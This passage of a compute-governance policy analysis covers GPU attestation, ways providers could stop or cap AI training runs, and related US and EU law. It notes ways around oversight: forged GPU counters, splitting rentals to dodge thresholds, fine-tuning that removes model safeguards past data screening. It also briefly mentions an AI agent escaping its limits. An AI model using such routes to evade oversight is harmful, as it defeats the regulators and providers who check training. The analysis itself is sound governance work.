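The effect of confidential mode on GPU counters is less clear. Monfared and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential mode gives basic protection to telemetry but doesn't guarantee a reliable account of how much the GPU has done. They add that the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that someone with enough host privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Before relying on NVML or DCGM readings, a provider would have to test which ones still work in confidential mode on each GPU model, and whether the provider or only the customer can read them.

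The provider may not lose much on large rentals with GPU pass-through, since it can't query the driver anyway. A managed training service would lose more, because a customer who wanted protection from the provider would have to take over the driver.

A small attested reporting program might satisfy both the provider and the customer. It would run inside the protected guest, add up the GPU's operations and send the provider a signed total each week. The customer could read its source code to confirm that it sent nothing else, and the provider could check its hash to confirm that the customer hadn't replaced it. A customer with root can delete this kind of program from a standard image, but attestation would let the provider detect its removal. The customer would have to give up root access to the part of the system where the program ran, and the program would need counters that nobody could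 forge. Monfared and colleagues suggest that their timing tests could supplement the official readings in confidential mode.

### How well do the protections hold?

All of this depends on a private key inside a chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat one of Intel's security modules in 2020, even though the module had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Some products have improved. For example, publicly known ways around secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

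Monfared and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers reverse-engineered the internals of NVIDIA's confidential mode and others broke its protection at low cost. They report that NVIDIA treats advanced physical attacks as out of scope, along with side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. That limit is reasonable for a product that protects a bank's data from a curious administrator, but it is a serious gap if a government wants to use the product to check a company that owns the machines and can open them.

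How much physical attacks matter therefore depends on who has the hardware. A customer who rents a server can't normally touch it, so the provider can trust the server's attestation more than a regulator could if the customer owned the machine. The customer has more reason to worry, because the provider can open the server. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. With that key, the attacker could sign false records on any computer. A provider could limit the damage by accepting only keys from GPUs in its own buildings.

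Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the security features of the current and next generation of AI chips were unlikely to be robust. Chip makers rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their designs, and they have commercial reasons to favour speed over security. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but fixing flaws in the silicon means replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

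### Attestation among other ways to verify

Baker and colleagues ask how rival governments could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They divide the task into verifying declared work and detecting undeclared work. Attestation mainly helps with the first, since a genuine certificate from one data centre is no evidence about a hidden one. They describe six methods, or "layers", and think each could eventually verify compliance largely on its own.

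| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the software and data they use | Attackers may break the chip's protections |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors and re-execution | Power meters estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work | Estimates leave room for error |
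| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The plot may involve few people, all of them loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden activity | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Attestation offers the most detailed view of what a chip has done, but it relies on reports from the same chip that runs the work. Network taps and sensors are less direct, but they are small, simple devices that both sides can inspect more easily than a GPU and replace without replacing the GPU.

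Sensors can also reveal work that a developer left out of its training record. If power readings suggest that a cluster did 10²⁶ operations but the checkpoints account for only 6 × 10²⁵, the developer would have to explain the other 4 × 10²⁵, even if every recorded step had passed the check. Idle time and poor efficiency could explain some of the gap, so the estimate must be accurate enough to leave little room for a hidden run.

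A compute provider is better placed than a foreign inspector to check what was run, because it already owns the switches, the power supplies and the building. It loses this advantage when it and the developer belong to the same company, since the two could agree to falsify the evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator for that case. Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on staff are the quickest to set up, and expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until research improves them.

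## Can a provider stop or limit training through the software it supplies?

A compute provider controls the customer's account, the network and the power, so it can halt almost any training run on its machines within minutes without using the software it supplies. Stopping one kind of training while leaving the customer's other work alone is much harder. The provider first has to know what the machines are doing, and on most large rentals the customer controls the software that could report this or limit only that training.

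Heim and colleagues describe a provider's enforcement role as restricting computing for customers who break the law or the provider's terms of service. In 2024 they judged it "highly feasible" for a provider to act against a whole account, but thought the provider could not act against a particular model unless it could see the customer's code or data.

### Ways to stop a run

The table lists the main options, starting with those furthest from the customer's code.

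| Action | What the provider must know first | Can the customer remove the control? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or close the account | Who the customer is and what it has done wrong | No, but it may open another account under a different name |
| Refuse or cap a cluster | How many machines the customer has, and for how long | No |
| Cut network access | Which machines the customer is using | No, if the rules are in the provider's switches |
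| Turn off the servers | Which machines the customer is using | No |
| Stop a job in the scheduler | Which job to stop | Yes on a managed cluster with root access, no in a managed training service |
| Limit functions in the GPU driver | Which functions the forbidden work needs | Yes, wherever the customer has root access |
| Refuse a request to a training API | What the request would do to the model | No |

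Suspending an account is the simplest option, and providers already use it widely. The provider's management software stops issuing machines to the customer and can shut down those the customer already has. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) presents this as the main advantage of rented computing over exported chips. An exporter cannot change how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, whereas rented computing "can be restricted or shut off at any stage".

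Suspending a customer's account could take down a service that other businesses rely on, because one account may contain a training run, a finished model that serves the public and years of stored data. Heim and colleagues list milder steps, such as ending only the suspect workload, reducing the customer's share of machines or imposing a fine. The provider could also slow the customer's access until an approval arrives, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment.

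A shutdown doesn't undo training that has already happened. A customer who saves a checkpoint every hour and copies it elsewhere loses about an hour's work, and can continue with any other provider that has enough suitable machines. Unless those providers refuse the customer too, the shutdown only delays the run.

A cap on the size of a cluster takes effect before training starts, and the provider can calculate a safe one without knowing anything about the customer's software. To keep a customer below C operations in t seconds, it can rent out at most N accelerators of peak speed P:

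N = C / (P × t)

To keep a customer below 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a provider would have to limit it to about 13,000 H100s if the customer trains in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit the limit is about half that, so a provider that doesn't know the format would have to set it at 6,500. This would restrict honest customers too much, since one who trained in 16-bit at 40 per cent utilisation on 6,500 GPUs would do only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The provider could allow exceptions. Heim and colleagues suggest that it withhold large clusters until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained any approval it needs. The provider would then have to check a document, which is much easier than checking a workload.

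If the provider blocks traffic between the machines, the training run stalls at the next exchange of gradients. Blocking only the internet connection would probably let the run continue, since training needs little from outside. The provider can enforce either block on bare metal if the rules are in its own switches. The rules are less secure on a BlueField card in its default mode, because the customer may be able to take over the card. The management controller can turn off a server whatever operating system it runs. On some servers it can also lower the GPUs' power limit, which slows all work on them, not only training.

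In a managed training service, the provider can end one job without stopping the customer's other jobs. On a managed cluster, a customer with root access can bypass the job scheduler by starting the training script directly on the machines.

A limit in the GPU driver could in principle be more selective, for example by slowing particular operations. But a customer with root access can install a different driver. It would also be hard to target training this way, because inference uses most of the same operations.

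### The mining limiter

NVIDIA has tried a limit of this kind. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that the company wanted gamers to have. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, then paid miners for doing a particular calculation. NVIDIA announced that February that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The limit relied on the driver, the card's firmware and the chip together.

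Within weeks, NVIDIA mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit. The company extended the limiter to more cards that year, but by mid-2022 mining programs had recovered full speed on most of them. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped relying on mining, so the limiter no longer had much purpose.

A limit on training would be harder to enforce than NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining. Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation, unlike anything in an ordinary game, whereas training methods change every year. Frontier developers also have more engineers than most miners did. On the other hand, NVIDIA could do little to miners once they had bought their cards, while a provider can close the account of a customer it catches removing a limit.

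More recent proposals put the limit below the driver. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2025 proposal by Petrie for firmware that enforces export controls through offline licences, and an anonymous 2026 proposal for hardware that slows down only targeted applications. They suggest this hardware could work with a classifier like theirs, so that chips would automatically restrict forbidden workloads. A customer with root access couldn't remove such a limit by changing the driver. But each false alarm from the classifier would slow down an innocent customer's machine before anyone checked the alarm.

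### Stopping a particular model

On ordinary rentals, the 2024 judgement about particular models still mostly holds. Classifiers have become better at recognising when a GPU is being used for training, but they can't identify the model. A provider could require attestation for access, which would verify what software a machine had loaded but not what the customer's script did afterwards.

A provider has more control over training in managed fine-tuning services and training APIs, where it carries out the training steps itself. It chooses which base models to offer, so it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It can also refuse a batch of data, delete a checkpoint, or refuse to let the customer download one. The provider can do all of this without any software on the customer's computer.

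The provider can also limit the size of a run exactly, because it counts the tokens as they arrive and doesn't have to estimate utilisation from power readings. Training all N weights of a model on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. A customer limited to 1 billion tokens on a model with 70 billion weights could therefore do at most 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the old 10²⁶ threshold. The low-rank training that Tinker offers takes somewhat less compute.

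Even a small run can do harm, because fine-tuning on a modest amount of data may remove a model's safeguards. Screening the data is more useful against this than a size limit. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would pass customers' training data through its moderation tools. Its documentation has since described safety tests on the finished model as well. Tinker's terms also allow a review of customers' content. Researchers have defeated this kind of screening, so a provider can't rely on it alone.

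Screening is also less simple than looking for forbidden text. A safety researcher might use dangerous instructions to train a model not to produce them. With Tinker's custom losses, the customer sends a weight wᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ for each token i. A training step with a small step size η then changes the token's log-probability ℓᵢ by roughly

Δℓᵢ ≈ −η wᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²

if the effects of the other tokens are small. A negative weight makes the token more likely and a positive weight makes it less likely. The provider therefore has to look at the weights as well as the text, and even then it sees one batch at a time. It may have to judge a whole series of requests to understand what the customer is teaching the model.

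### The law in December 2026

Laws can require compute providers to identify their customers and to inspect workloads. Providers can use their business records to identify who is renting the machines and who owns that company, but they may need software or measurements to find out what the machines are doing.

| Measure | Status | Must providers identify customers? | Must they inspect workloads? |
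|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Rescinded in January 2025 | It ordered rules for foreign customers | It ordered reports of large foreign training runs |
| US customer-identification rule (proposed January 2024) | Apparently never finalised | Yes, foreign customers | Partly, to find large training runs |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | Yes, with checks on ownership | No general duty, though some provisions depend on use |
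| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | It would let the government regulate remote access | Would depend on later rules |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | No | No, reports would be voluntary |
| EU AI Act | In force | No, its duties are on AI developers and users | No |

The 2024 proposal came closest to requiring inspection. Heim and colleagues explain that US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity, check whether any were running training workloads with certain technical properties, and report large training runs. Critics objected that the identity checks covered all foreign customers, including those with no interest in AI, and threatened privacy and the competitiveness of US providers.

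The reporting of training runs lost its legal basis when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The identity checks also rested on an older order from January 2021, so they could still have gone ahead, but the Commerce Department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule. Even before the rescission, the government could make a provider cut off an account only if it belonged to a foreign customer with a record of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later, and none of these powers covered domestic developers.

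US policy has since concentrated on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to send such chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient had its headquarters in China or certain other places. But CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, didn't treat cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it couldn't buy.

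Some rules for chip exporters already touched on this gap. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) required applicants for certain export licences to list any remote users who were based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company was. It also required the firm receiving the chips to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if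 the data centre later starts selling that much computing to such a company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says BIS will decide each application case by case.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that TechCrunch published and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. At full speed, those chips would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule affects rentals far smaller than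 a frontier training cluster.

A provider can check a rental against this threshold using its own records, since the threshold depends on the capacity rented, not on how heavily the customer uses it. The provider must also find out who owns the customer. If a data centre won't give its chip supplier enough information about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

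Two provisions do depend on what customers use the machines for. The rule covers customers from other countries if they train or provide models for a restricted company, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. But a data centre can ask customers about their clients and purposes and record the answers without running a monitoring program on the instance. If a customer lied, the provider would need the same evidence as in any other investigation.

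The rule applies to chips that suppliers export or transfer, so it appears not to cover computing that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by letting BIS regulate remote access directly, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

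The bill was still a proposal in November, when Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that NVIDIA had warned customers about it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* named three other chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a milder bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

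The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the model's developer, not the company that rented out the machines, has to notify the authorities. Other EU laws require large data centres to report their energy use, and cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. None of these laws makes a provider find out what its customers are training. The Digital Services Act even forbids EU governments to impose a general duty on hosting services, including cloud storage, to monitor what customers store.

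Contracts restrict inspection further. Under the terms that Heim and colleagues cite, providers may look at customers' data without consent only to keep the cluster healthy or when "legally compelled". A provider that inspected training code on its own initiative to look for dangerous models might therefore break its contract, though a government could still require the inspection by law. Providers could also change the terms. Heim and colleagues suggest adding rules on AI development, which providers could enforce without waiting for a law.

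### The case against giving providers this role

Frontier companies keep providers' privileged programs off their machines partly to protect commercial secrets. A provider can reply that it needs only rental records to suspend an account or cap a cluster. Heim and colleagues add that strict privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and usually place fewer limits on data about companies. The provider's reply is weaker for training APIs, where it can read the training data. The November rule also creates a new problem, because data centres may have to tell their hardware suppliers about their own customers, and a large supplier could learn a good deal about the market this way.

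Mistaken shutdowns would be expensive. Stopping a run on 16,000 GPUs for one day would waste 384,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.1 per cent of a 90-day run. Automatic shutdowns would make such mistakes common, since a classifier's alarms are mostly false when few machines are training. Providers could avoid much of this damage by asking the customer for an explanation and stopping the run only if the answer doesn't fit the evidence. Heim and colleagues also want an appeal process. But waiting for an explanation gives a dishonest customer time to copy the latest checkpoint elsewhere, so a provider has to weigh the harm of stopping an innocent customer against the risk that a guilty one will move the run to other machines.

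A government could also misuse the power to stop training. Heim and colleagues point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist intelligence work when the state orders it, and to US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Those powers concern information, but the same providers would receive orders to shut customers down. Chip makers face political pressure too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump lobbied NVIDIA's board before it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, 11 days after he resigned.

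Confidential computing can protect a customer's data from government demands, but it can't prevent the customer's machines from being shut down, so protection against arbitrary shutdowns has to come from law. Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on when developers can access large amounts of computing power, official channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority between them. These measures would help in countries where courts can hold the government to its own rules, though foreign customers may still prefer a provider in their own country.

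Customers may also move to providers in countries with fewer rules. Heim and Egan used this argument in 2023 against a general ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. They feared the ban would reduce the US share of the cloud market and encourage China to develop its own technology, and they recommended restricting only specific organisations of concern. The Commerce Department has since chosen a broader rule that applies to the chips wherever they are, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by moving from an American provider to a Malaysian one that uses the same hardware.

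A customer could still avoid the rule by using chips made without US technology, or by renting 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, including those that share workloads digitally, but to count this capacity, each provider would have to know about the others. US officials also expect some countries to tolerate evasion. The November rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS chose these five countries because of the risk that the chips would end up elsewhere.

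### Developers that own their computers

Some of the largest AI developers, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, so the same company owns the account system, the switches, the management controllers and the training code. Its managers can give these controls to a separate infrastructure team, which might stop a rogue employee or an AI agent that had escaped its limits. This separation doesn't restrain the managers themselves, because they can order the team to let the run continue.

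The company's control is incomplete because only the chip maker, NVIDIA, can sign firmware for its GPUs. But the owner decides when to install a new version, and NVIDIA says its GPUs have no kill switch. Enforcing a limit through the chip would require the same protection against tampering that reliable usage readings require, built into the hardware before the developer buys it.

Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape oversight by classing its computing as internal or failing to name itself as a customer. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this. It required the owner of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second (about 101,000 H100s), with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, to report the cluster's existence and location. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 33,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so a developer could have done a reportable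 run on a cluster too small to report. The developer would still have had to report the run, but if it didn't, a regulator wouldn't have known where to look.

A register of sales and transfers of advanced chips could reveal these smaller clusters. Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing compute providers, possibly rewarding compliance with access to the newest chips, and requiring a company's computing business to be sufficiently independent of its AI developers. They compare a company that supplies compute to its own AI developers with a corporation that runs its own bank. Similar difficulties arise when the provider and developer are separate firms with close financial ties, as Microsoft and OpenAI were when the paper was written.

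If a regulator ordered such a company to stop training, the regulator would depend on the company's own staff to carry out the order. The GPUs in a cluster of 16,000 H100s can draw about 11 megawatts, so an electricity supplier could confirm for the regulator that the whole cluster had shut down, unless the company generated its own power. If the GPUs kept running, the supplier could not confirm that the company had switched them from training to serving its customers.
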